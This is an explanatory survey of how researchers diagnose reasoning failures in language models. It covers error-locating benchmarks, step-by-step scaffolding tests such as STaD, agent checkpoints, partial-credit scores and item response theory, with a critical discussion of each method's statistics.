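Better plan scores led to better results, though not in proportion. In one experiment, Gemini 3 Pro criticised other models' plans, the models revised them, and the team ran both versions in two simulated environments. In one of them, τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge marked correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but its average reward only from 0.62 to 0.69. The critiques used the benchmark's own error types, so some of the improvement may have been in what the judge checks for rather than in what makes a plan work.

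### Noticing, locating and explaining errors

Self-checking combines several abilities. In one problem, James turned 27 three years ago, and in five years Matt will be twice James's age, so Matt is now 65. A faulty solution correctly works out that James will be 35 in five years, but then writes 2(x + 5) = 35 and concludes that Matt is 12.5. A checker could notice that 12.5 must be wrong without knowing why. It could then locate the error in the equation, explain that it doubles Matt's age instead of James's, and correct it to x + 5 = 70.

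Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-GSM8K*, tested all of these abilities except repair. They had a small mathematics model write 2,999 solutions to GSM8K problems and variants of them, and people marked where each faulty solution first went wrong. The models under test had to say whether each solution was sound, name the first wrong step, and explain the error. The combined score is

score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × locating + w₃ × explaining.

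MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the model's verdicts separate sound solutions from faulty ones. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing or accepting everything. The locating and explaining scores are the shares of all faulty solutions in which the model correctly locates or explains the error, and an explanation counts only if the model also named the right step. Zeng and colleagues chose the weights that best separated the models, and the published scores fit weights of 0.2 for MCC, 0.3 for locating and 0.5 for explaining. A model that judged every solution correctly but located no errors would score 20%.

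| Model | Sound solutions accepted | Faulty solutions rejected | First error located | Located and explained | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.3 | 96.8 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| o1-mini | 93.3 | 95.6 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6 | 83.0 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.3 | 93.8 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 22.6 |

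The stronger models had the most trouble locating the error. o1-preview rejected nearly all the faulty solutions but found the first error in only 68.3% of them. It could explain 96% of the errors it found. A model can reject a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, but to locate the error it has to follow the steps.

The rejection rate for faulty solutions means little by itself, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also rejected most of the sound ones. The rate can also depend on the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 51.7% to 8.1% when the prompt included two sound examples and one faulty one. The explanation scores are probably a little high, because GPT-4 Turbo graded the explanations and, in a comparison with human graders, it accepted 218 of 626 explanations that people had judged wrong.

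### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks models to find only the first error in a solution, or to state that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level. In one problem, the task is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. This first error is clear, but people could disagree about whether the next step is also wrong, because it follows correctly from the mistake.

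A checker's score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of its accuracy a on faulty solutions and b on sound ones, which penalises a checker that does well on only one group. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B accepted 98.5% of the sound solutions in GSM8K, the easiest of *ProcessBench*'s four parts, but found the first error in only 45.9% of the faulty ones. Its harmonic mean was 63%, compared with an ordinary average of 72%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 80% with the same simple prompt and about 87% with a more elaborate checking method.

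False positives were far more common on harder problems. Among *ProcessBench* solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K problems, compared with 51.8% on olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024 or earlier, so these are not current error rates.

Checkers score much lower when stronger models write the solutions. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematicians marked every step. The team then tested 29 checkers on them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model (a model trained to score individual steps), scored 78.3% on *ProcessBench* but 37.3% on *Hard2Verify*. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0% to 2.5%, because weak checkers accepted almost everything.

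GPT-5 scored 89.5% for detecting whether a solution contained an error, but 69.7% for identifying the first wrong step. When it instead labelled every step, and the first step it labelled wrong counted as its answer, its score rose to 75.7%. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 62.8%. Some of the apparent inability to locate errors therefore comes from how the question is asked.

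People also find it hard to agree on the first error in a solution. Zheng and colleagues had up to five experts check each solution and discarded about 30% of them because no three experts agreed, so the clearer cases remained. Later benchmarks apply the same task to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers science and logic, and Agent Error Bench, described in *GPRM* (2026), tests whether a model can identify the earliest critical error in an agent's run and the part of the agent responsible.

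#### Checking against a correct solution

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested whether models find errors more accurately when they are given a correct solution and so don't have to solve the problem themselves. They told six models from 2024 that a solution was faulty and asked for the first wrong step. On competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 39.3% to 43.7% when it also saw a correct solution. It rose to 49.4% when GPT-4o first used that solution to rewrite the faulty one with as few changes as possible. The original correct solution often takes a different route from the faulty one, which makes their steps hard to match up.

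In a manual check of 90 rewritten solutions, five of the six models got at least 93% right, so repairing an error when shown the answer was easier than locating the error.

The sixth model, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, got about 70% right. In the problem about Matt's age, it replaced the wrong equation with an equivalent one, x + 5 = 35/2. It then made several false deductions, concluded that x was 30, and finally gave the correct answer, 65. SMART's correction task checks only the final answer, so it would count this as a successful repair.

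### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Many checking tests use errors that researchers or their programs have planted. Planting an error takes little effort, and nobody has to search for it afterwards. Marking the natural errors in *Hard2Verify*'s 200 solutions took more than 500 hours. But a test of planted errors is useful only if a model that finds them can also find its own errors.

There are good reasons to doubt this. A planted error often clashes with the text around it, while a model's own error usually fits with what follows. The misunderstanding that caused the model's error may also persist when the model rereads the solution. Pandit and colleagues also object that errors inserted by a language model may not resemble natural ones.

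There is little direct evidence on whether training on artificial errors helps models find natural ones. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on about 5,000 solutions with errors planted by GPT-4 and 4,000 correct ones. The model located 20.8% of natural errors and explained 6.3%. They don't report how well it found planted errors, so it may have learned little about locating or explaining errors of either kind. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial examples raised a checker's average *ProcessBench* score from 4.1% to 19.2%. Some skill carried over, but the artificial examples were symbolic problems rather than ordinary mathematics, so the change of subject may explain the low score as much as the kind of error does.

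*Hard2Verify* allows a comparison of how well a model catches its own errors and other models' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude. It may be worse at spotting its own errors, or those errors may have been subtler, since GPT-5 also found them the hardest to catch. There is slightly better evidence that Gemini favoured its own work, since it accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's.

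### Whether models correct themselves

Studies from 2023 and 2024, which Zheng and colleagues cite, argued that general language models struggle to find and correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues (2024), whom Srivatsa and colleagues cite, attributed the problem to difficulty finding errors, because models could correct an error once someone told them where it was.

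Reasoning models are better at checking solutions. In *MR-GSM8K*, the two o1 models did far better than GPT-4 Turbo. Checking also improves with longer reasoning. In *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5% for labelling steps at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6% at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped.

A model can recognise a bad line of thought and still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of unhelpful thought: rambling, irrelevant, directed at a slightly different question, or leading to a wrong answer. The models could identify most of these thoughts when asked. But when the team planted the same thoughts in the models' own reasoning, the models often continued from them and did much worse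 on the problems. Larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts.

Sun, Wang and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes when models revise their plans. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for six open models from 2025.

| Basis for the revision | Whole plans | Step-wise plans |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own review | +3.4 | −7.9 |
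| Its own review, with a list of error types | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| A critic's comments | +14.8 | +3.7 |
| A critic's comments, with the list | +30.8 | +4.7 |

When the models reviewed their own plans without help, whole plans improved little and step-wise plans got worse, much as the earlier studies would suggest. Giving the models the list of error types improved whole plans a lot, but that list is also part of the marking scheme.

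The difference between the columns may come partly from the models' starting accuracy. If a model starts with accuracy A, and its review fixes a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − A)r − Ad. When r and d are both 20%, a model that starts at 22% gains about 11 points, while one that starts at 79% loses about 12, although both review equally well. The six models started between 9% and 31% on whole plans and between 60% and 79% on step-wise ones. To measure self-correction properly, researchers need to report r and d separately.

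### Whether good checkers are good solvers

Models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at checking it. Pandit and colleagues found that models' ranking as checkers roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, though they don't report a correlation coefficient. Among checking skills, Zeng and colleagues found that noticing errors had a correlation of 0.80 with locating them and 0.75 with explaining them.

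There are large exceptions, especially among models trained narrowly on mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 87.3% of the competition problems in Srivatsa and colleagues' study but located only 21.9% of the errors without a reference, while GPT-4o solved 76.2% and located 39.3%.

Whether a model solves a problem is only weakly related to whether it can find the error in someone else's solution to it. Srivatsa and colleagues measured this link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no outcomes are unrelated. Phi was below 0.2 in every setting, though it often can't reach 1. For example, Llama 3.1 405B solved 92.2% of the school-level problems and located 49.9% of the errors, which limits phi to about 0.29. The measured value was −0.01, so the link was very weak even relative to that limit.

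Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking is easier than solving, because each of the three models judged the steps in its own solutions more accurately than it had written them. But a model that wrote 60% of its steps correctly could label every step as correct and be right 60% of the time, matching its solving accuracy without finding a single error. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to doing this, since it labelled the overwhelming majority of steps as correct, regardless of who had written them.

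## Finding the failing step by supplying the earlier ones

To find where a model goes wrong, researchers can give it the correct results of the early steps and ask it to finish the problem. Educators call this kind of temporary support scaffolding. If the model fails with only the first result supplied but succeeds with the first two, it probably goes wrong at the second step. Self-checking tests instead ask a model to find the faulty step in a finished solution.

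### How STaD works

An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, automated this search. Their method, developed at IBM, uses a strong "teacher" model to prepare tests for a weaker target model:

1. The teacher splits a problem into at most six steps. Each step is a single operation, and the last one gives the final answer.
2. The teacher solves every step.
3. The teacher rewrites the problem several times. Version j includes the results of the first j steps. The last result stays hidden, so a problem with K steps has K − 1 versions.
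4. The teacher solves each version. If it gets any of them wrong, the program discards the problem, because one of the supplied results may be faulty.
5. The target model tries the original problem and, if it fails, the rewritten versions.

The target's minimum level, k, is the smallest j at which it succeeds. A k of 0 means it needed no help, and a k of −1 means it failed every version.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The steps are 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used, 16 − 7 = 9 eggs left, and 9 × 2 = $18. Suppose a model gets the original problem wrong. Version 1 includes the fact that Janet uses seven eggs, and the model fails again. Version 2 includes the fact that she has nine eggs to sell, and the model answers $18, so k is 2. An and colleagues conclude that this model can multiply but can't do the subtraction when it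 also has to multiply afterwards.

To compare failures across problems, the teacher lists 20 to 40 skills for each benchmark and assigns every step to one of them. The skills in the first k steps are the problem's bottleneck. The bottleneck therefore depends on how the teacher divides the problem. Elsewhere in the same paper, the egg problem has five steps. The first reads off the 16 eggs, and the next two subtract the eggs used for breakfast and for muffins. With that division, the same failure would have a different k and perhaps a different bottleneck.

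### Results for six small models

An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Granite 3.3 families. Without help, the models solved 78–94% of GSM8K problems, 18–46% of questions about dates and times, and 25–46% of hard competition problems. The date and time questions are the most informative because many of them need the same sequence of skills.

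Qwen 3B and Granite 8B had almost the same accuracy on the time questions, 31.84% and 32.46%. But on 65 questions about scheduling meetings, Qwen 3B failed 23% even with full help, while Granite 8B failed 8%. An and colleagues take this as evidence that models with similar scores can have different skill gaps.

However, full help on these questions already includes the answer. In one scheduling question, Brandon is free from 11 to 12:30 and from 2:30 to 4:30, and Levi is free from 9 to 11:30 and from 4:30 to 5. The model must count the possible half-hour meetings. The teacher's steps are to find the overlap, list the possible slots, count them, and write the answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. With the results of every step but the last, the model has already been given the count of one and only has to format it, so a failure at that level is weak evidence of a problem with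 scheduling.

The pattern is clearer on another 61 time questions, which involve converting units, doing two calculations, converting back and writing the answer in JSON. For each model, this table shows its accuracy on the formatting step alone, across all the time questions, and the share of the 61 questions it failed with full help.

| Model | Formatting step alone | Unsolved with full help |
|---|---|---|
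| Qwen 7B | 70% | 0% |
| Granite 8B | 66% | 0% |
| Qwen 3B | 55% | 2% |
| Granite 2B | 53% | 31% |
| Llama 8B | 42% | 28% |
| Llama 3B | 38% | 59% |

The models that were worst at formatting left the most questions unsolved, though with only six models this could be a coincidence. An and colleagues call the unsolved questions "intractable" and suggest that they demand higher-level reasoning. For many of the time questions, trouble with the output format is a simpler explanation.

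They also found that Qwen 7B's success rate on time questions was 22% when they supplied only the overlap between people's schedules, and 44% when they supplied the meeting slots as well. They conclude that failures often come from interactions between skills. But supplying the slots removes a step and may sometimes give away the count, so some increase was inevitable. To show an interaction, they would need to find that the two skills fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict.

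#### Why early steps get the blame

A model might get each step of the egg problem right 90% of the time, with its errors on one version unrelated to its errors on another. After failing the original problem, it would have an 81% chance of solving version 1, which has two steps left. STaD would therefore trace 81% of its failures to the addition and only 17% to the subtraction, although the model is equally good at both. The remaining 2% would count as unsolvable.

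Each supplied result leaves the model fewer steps in which to slip, so random errors look like weakness in the early steps. An and colleagues conclude that failures stem from "early breakdowns" in coordinating skills. On the hard competition problems, the most common bottleneck was turning words into algebra, which usually comes near the start. That may be a real weakness, but the method would tend to produce the same pattern even if the model were no weaker at that step. Running each version of the problem many times would help, because supplying the result of a weak step should raise the success rate more than supplying the others.

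### Objections to the method

An and colleagues count a problem as solvable with help if the model gets any version of it right. A five-step problem has four versions, so a model with a 20% chance of answering each one correctly, regardless of the help, would seem to benefit on 59% of the problems it had failed. An and colleagues don't report how the models would have done with the same number of extra attempts at the original question.

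Another objection is that the supplied results might leak the answer. To test this, An and colleagues selected only versions that the models had solved, so accuracy started at 100%. They then replaced each supplied value with a placeholder, and accuracy fell to an average of 11.8% across three models.

This control shows that the values matter, but it can't rule out leakage, because a placeholder would remove a leaked answer too. It may also make some problems impossible to solve. In one example, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, and the rewritten version gives only his total spending of $130,000. If a placeholder replaces that total, nobody can work out his profit.

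In a separate check of the teacher's steps, Claude Opus 4.6 received the intermediate steps and their results, but not the original question. It recovered the final answer for 87.5% of the GSM8K problems and about 99% of the others. This is evidence that the steps are complete, as An and colleagues say, and it also shows that a model given all the steps can have little work left to do.

The results might also depend on the teacher. When An and colleagues replaced the original teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, with Opus 4.6, an average of 3.7 of each model's top five bottlenecks on the time questions stayed the same. But under the original teacher, pairs of different models already share an average of 3.4 of their top five across the six models tested. Most of the agreement between teachers may therefore reflect the skills that the time questions require, rather than the weaknesses of a particular model.

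Finally, discarding problems that the teacher gets wrong makes the hardest benchmark easier, leaving only 773 of its 1,324 problems. Granite 8B solved 46% of the remaining problems but only 23% of the discarded ones, so the diagnosis leaves out many of the problems that are hardest for models. An and colleagues acknowledge this bias. On the other two benchmarks, the filter raised Granite's accuracy by less than 2.5 points.

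### Separating the plan from the results

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) uses a test with better controls. A teacher model writes a "roadmap" of intermediate goals for each problem. The target model gets eight attempts without help, eight with the roadmap, and eight with the roadmap and the correct result for each goal. The final step stays hidden, and a program flags any supplied result that equals the final answer.

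For comparison, the target model also gets eight attempts with each of three unhelpful or partly helpful prompts. The table shows how many problems the models solved at least once. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted the main set of 354 problems, and a related model attempted 38 AIME problems that it had failed in an earlier screening.

| Help | Main set (354) | AIME (38) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 2 |
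| Roadmap for a different problem | 78 | 5 |
| General advice on breaking a problem down | 96 | 5 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 | 17 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong results | 119 | 14 |
| Correct roadmap, correct results | 140 | 15 |

Every row allowed the same number of attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the benefit of the correct roadmap. On the main set, the models solved 27 more problems with the roadmap, and another 17 when they were also given the correct results. On the AIME problems, the correct results added nothing. Much of the models' difficulty therefore lay in knowing what to work out. STaD can't isolate this difficulty, because each of its versions supplies part of the plan and the results together.

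In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) took university science and engineering problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed and broke the instructors' solutions into sub-questions with answers, about eleven per problem. Supplying sub-questions with their answers consistently helped more than supplying the sub-questions alone. One sub-question with its answer could help nearly as much as a long series without answers. The answers added most in the middle of a solution, where a step often combines several earlier results.

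The two studies used different models and problems, but the size of the steps may also matter. Wang and colleagues' roadmaps have about two goals per problem, so each goal reveals a large part of the plan. A list of eleven small sub-questions leaves the model with more intermediate values to get wrong.

When given the correct results of all earlier steps, Gemini got the next one right about 80–90% of the time. Gao and colleagues infer that individual steps are not the main obstacle. But even at 90% per step, a model would get eleven steps in a row right only 31% of the time if its errors were independent, so errors on individual steps could account for many of the failures.

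#### Failures that remain with full help

If a model fails even when given every result, it may be unable to combine them, or the help may be inadequate. Wang and colleagues examined 100 problems that their model had failed at every level. In 50 cases, the roadmap left out a necessary step. In another 26, the reference answer or the marking was wrong. Only 18 looked like genuine failures to combine the results.

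They then gave those 18 problems, with all the intermediate results, to another 8-billion-parameter model, which solved 16 of them at least once. One of the other two is a convincing case of failure after the intermediate steps. The model reached both intermediate goals separately in all eight attempts, but when given both results, it still failed the whole problem all eight times. Given the same results, the larger gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

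STaD's filter should remove some inadequate help, because the teacher has to solve every version. But some can still pass, because a strong teacher can fill in a missing step that a weak target model may not be able to work out.

Wang and colleagues repeated their test with a second teacher. With the new roadmaps, gpt-oss-20b had the same outcome as with the first teacher's on 83% of the problems, and on 87% when it also had the results. Each diagnosis combines these outcomes with a test of whether the model can reach every goal separately. The two teachers' roadmaps led to the same diagnosis on only 22 of 39 problems, all of which the model had solved without help.

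The main cause was that the second teacher wrote about seven goals per problem instead of two, which gave the model more chances to fail one. When Wang and colleagues required the model to reach only half of the goals, agreement rose to 29 of 39.

### Checkpoints in agent tasks

An agent can fail a long task before it reaches the step the task is meant to test. Suppose a task tests whether an agent can remember a value and use it later. If the agent never finds the value, the run provides no evidence about its memory.

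Researchers can allow for this by defining milestones (intermediate states the task must pass through) and adding checkpoints that record whether each run reached them. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, call reaching the relevant milestone "exposure". They report the overall success rate, the share of runs that reached the milestone, and the success rate among those runs.

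In one long workflow, set in a simulated computer environment, the agent had to find a value, complete several other actions and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5 of 15. Flash found the value in only six runs and succeeded in five of those. Nine of its ten failures therefore happened before it had to remember the value, although the final scores alone could suggest a memory problem.

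Six runs are too few to estimate a rate well, since five successes in six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. In a larger follow-up, Flash succeeded in 205 of the 210 runs in which it found the value. Both rates cover only runs in which the agent found the value. If it does so more often in easier versions of the task, the rate will overstate its success on the harder ones.

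Checkpoints show where a run stopped, but not why. Shao and colleagues suspected that Flash was confused about an early part of the task, so they compared a short hint with an irrelevant message of the same length. In 87 matched pairs of runs, Flash found the value 95.4% of the time with the hint and 65.5% with the irrelevant message. The hint revealed less than the results in STaD, because the agent still had to find the value itself.

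With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint instead lowered the rate of finding the value from 98.9% to 79.1%. The model also succeeded in only 36% of the runs in which it found the value, so most of its failures now came later in the task. Shao and colleagues didn't establish why, but their result shows that a diagnosis of one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Full marks and partial credit

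Some agent benchmarks also give credit for completing part of a task. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested agents on KNOWS, their benchmark of 110 tasks that involve researching topics on the web and producing documents, spreadsheets or slide decks. Each task has about 25 checks. A program makes some of them, such as whether a heading is bold, and a language model makes others, such as whether an image suits the topic.

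One task is to make a slide deck about the history of video games for a school class. The task has 22 checks in four groups: six for the title slide, eight for the content slides, four for the summary slide and four for the images. Gill and colleagues call each group a checkpoint, although the groups mostly test parts of the finished product rather than stages of the work.

Suppose a task has C checkpoints, and the agent passes kⱼ of the Sⱼ checks in checkpoint j. Gill and colleagues calculate four scores:

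- Success rate: 1 if the agent passes every check, and 0 otherwise.
- Average successful checkpoints: the share of checkpoints for which kⱼ = Sⱼ.
- Average checkpoint fraction: (1/C) × Σ(kⱼ/Sⱼ), which gives every checkpoint the same weight.
- Step fraction: Σkⱼ/ΣSⱼ, which gives every check the same weight.

Two invented slide decks show how the scores differ. One fails a single check in each group, while the other is perfect except that it has no images.

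| Score | One fault in each group | No images |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average successful checkpoints | 0% | 75% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | 80.2% | 75% |
| Step fraction | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Both decks pass 18 of the 22 checks. A teacher might prefer the deck without images, which needs only one kind of repair, or the deck with four small faults, which may be usable as is. None of the formulas weights the faults by importance.

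The choice of score affected the real results too. These are three of the agents that Gill and colleagues tested, with scores in percent:

| Agent | Success rate | Successful checkpoints | Checkpoint fraction | Step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet browser with Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with open-source browser software | 0 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with the same software, without screenshots | 0 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 38.0 |

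Comet, the best agent, fully completed only three of the 110 tasks. Every other agent scored zero, so they can't be ranked by success rate. They can be ranked by partial scores, though the order sometimes depends on which score is used. GPT-5.5 completed more whole checkpoints than Opus 4.7 did with the open-source software, but was slightly behind it on the other two partial scores.

Partial credit can also give useless work a respectable score. One of Comet's slide decks had a checkpoint fraction of 54% and a step fraction of 59%, but its layout was so messy that the deck was unusable. Its score for successful checkpoints, 14%, was a better measure of its usefulness.

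The success rate is very sensitive to marking errors. The automatic verdict matched an expert's in 82 of 100 sampled checks, and the errors included both wrong passes and wrong fails. The team's own reference products passed every check. But if each of 25 checks had an independent 5% chance of failing good work, only 28% of perfect products would pass them all.

One mistake can also make an agent fail many checks. If a slide is missing, the checks on its heading, citation and image may all fail, even though the agent never attempted those parts. Of Comet's 124 failures on one kind of structural check, 84 came from a single task template, for which it had produced slide decks without the requested structure. The step fraction counts these as 84 separate failures. An exposure-based score would leave out checks on parts the agent never produced and report the missing parts separately.

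## Inferring skills statistically from many answers

Separate tests, supplied results and checkpoints require someone to prepare new material for each problem, whereas statistical methods can start from ordinary records of which models got which questions right. If a model gets most algebra questions right and most geometry questions wrong, it may be better at algebra, or the geometry questions may have been harder. The statistician first has to distinguish between these two explanations.

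### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 88% if the model's ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable.

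A fuller version adds two numbers for each question. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance of guessing correctly:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

*K-12EduBench* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fitted this version to the answers of 23 language models in nine school subjects. The estimated abilities correlated with plain accuracy at 0.94 to 0.99 in eight subjects and 0.80 in English. High correlations are expected when all the models answer the same questions, because the Rasch model always gives the same estimated ability to test-takers with the same number of right answers on the same questions. The theory is more useful for comparing models that answered different questions, and for predicting the answer to a particular question.

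### Which skills each question needs

One ability per model can't reveal a weakness in arithmetic. For that, the statistician needs several abilities per model and a table, called a Q-matrix, that records which skills each question needs. Here is one for three versions of the problem about Weng's babysitting pay:

| Question | Set-up | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an expression for her pay | 1 | 0 |
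| What is 12 × (50/60)? | 0 | 1 |
| How much does she earn? | 1 | 1 |

A simple model with several abilities adds up the abilities that a question needs, subtracts the difficulty, and puts the result into the Rasch formula. Suppose all three questions have a difficulty of 1. These are the predicted chances of success for three invented models:

| Model | Set-up ability | Arithmetic ability | Expression | Calculation | Whole problem |
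|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 73% |

The first two questions distinguish the models, but the whole problem doesn't, because the result depends only on the sum of the two abilities. Asking a thousand more problems like it wouldn't help. Most word-problem benchmarks consist almost entirely of such problems, so their scores can't separate set-up from arithmetic unless some questions depend more on one skill and the matrix records this.

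Adding abilities also lets a strength make up for a weakness, which is often unrealistic. Being excellent at multiplication doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to multiply. A conjunctive model instead assumes that a test-taker solves a problem only by applying every required skill successfully. If there are no slips or guesses, a test-taker with only the first skill, only the second, or neither fails every whole problem. We can distinguish these three cases by using the other two questions, but not from whole problems alone. Even the conjunctive model may overestimate performance on whole problems, because language models sometimes solve every part of a problem and still fail the whole, a shortfall known as the compositionality gap.

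### Thirty-five mathematical abilities

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, applied this approach on a much larger scale. They used 41 models' answers to 2,599 mathematics questions from the benchmarks MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH500. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1.

A language model listed the abilities that each question seemed to need and organised them into a hierarchy, which experts revised. The final list has 22 areas of knowledge, such as polynomials and probability, and 13 thinking skills, such as breaking a problem into parts. A language model then labelled every question with abilities from this list, and experts checked a random tenth of the labels.

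The resulting Q-matrix is uneven. The skill "synthesis and evaluation" applies to 62% of the questions. The skills of carrying out a procedure and designing one apply to none, so the answers provide no information about either. Translating a real situation into mathematics, which is close to Cheng and colleagues' "abstract formulation", applies to only three questions. That seems far too few for a collection that includes elementary-school word problems, so the labels probably miss many cases.

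To estimate a model's abilities, Zhang and colleagues take its ability on each skill a question needs, subtract the question's difficulty, and multiply the difference by the question's discrimination. A small neural network turns the results into a chance of success. They keep the network's weights from being negative, so more ability can never lower the predicted chance.

#### Predicting unseen answers

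The most important test is whether the abilities predict answers to questions the program hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of a correct answer than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

They fitted the abilities on 90% of a benchmark's questions and predicted the other 10%, repeating this with ten random splits. Each model's average AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89. When they fitted the abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.86. With separate lists of abilities for other subjects, the AUC was 0.79 in physics, 0.78 in computer science and 0.77 in chemistry.

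The comparison unfairly made the 35 abilities look far better than a single overall ability, which had an AUC of exactly 0.500. The difficulty of an unseen question is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues gave every such question the same difficulty. A predictor with one ability per model must then give all of a model's unseen questions the same chance of success, so its AUC will be 0.5 however good the ability estimate is. The predictor with 35 abilities could still use the skill labels to tell questions apart.

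The labels may have helped just by showing which questions were hard. If all 41 models find integrals harder than fractions, labelling a question "integral calculus" improves the prediction for every model, even if no model has an unusual weakness in calculus. One check would be to predict each model's answers from another model's skill profile, adjusted for overall ability. If these predictions were nearly as good as those from the model's own profile, the profiles would contain little information about individual models.

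Zhang and colleagues offer two other kinds of evidence that the abilities are real. First, for 18 of the 35 abilities, the estimates correlated above 0.7 with accuracy on the relevant questions in at least two benchmarks. This is partly circular, since the estimates came from the same answers. The second kind is more informative because it compares estimates from different benchmarks. For 14 of the 19 abilities with more than ten questions in every benchmark, the estimates from each pair of benchmarks correlated above 0.5. But a model that is good at everything would have high estimates for every ability on both benchmarks, so overall ability could also produce these correlations.

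### One ability and a predicted difficulty

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the single-ability approach more fairly. It used the Rasch model and an estimate of each new task's difficulty to predict whether coding agents would succeed on individual tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rated features of each task, such as how complex the required fix is and how easy it is to verify, and another language model produced a numerical summary of the task's text. A regression fitted to tasks that agents had already attempted used these ratings and summaries to predict the difficulty of the rest. The table shows the AUC on unseen tasks from four benchmarks.

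| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | With predicted difficulty | With difficulty fitted to all the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

These figures come from the pooled answers of many agents, so they aren't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures, which cover one model at a time. But they show that task descriptions can greatly improve predictions even when ability isn't divided into separate skills.

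The last column is an upper limit, because the program had already been given the answers it was predicting. In a cleaner test on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues hid individual answers but gave the program other agents' answers to the same tasks. It predicted the hidden answers with an AUC of 0.939. In this test, an agent's ability was the sum of two numbers, one for its language model and one for the software that connects the model to tools. Once other agents' results have established how hard a task is, separate skills can explain little more on this benchmark.

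The predicted difficulties depend partly on the reference solution and its tests, which may not exist for a new task. Ratings based on the problem statement alone gave an AUC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified. Predictions also got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted the fourth, the best AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO.

### Switching off parts of a model

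A Q-matrix records someone's judgment of which skills a question needs. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the needed skills by experiment. They damaged the parts of a model that seemed to support one ability, then measured how much its benchmark scores fell.

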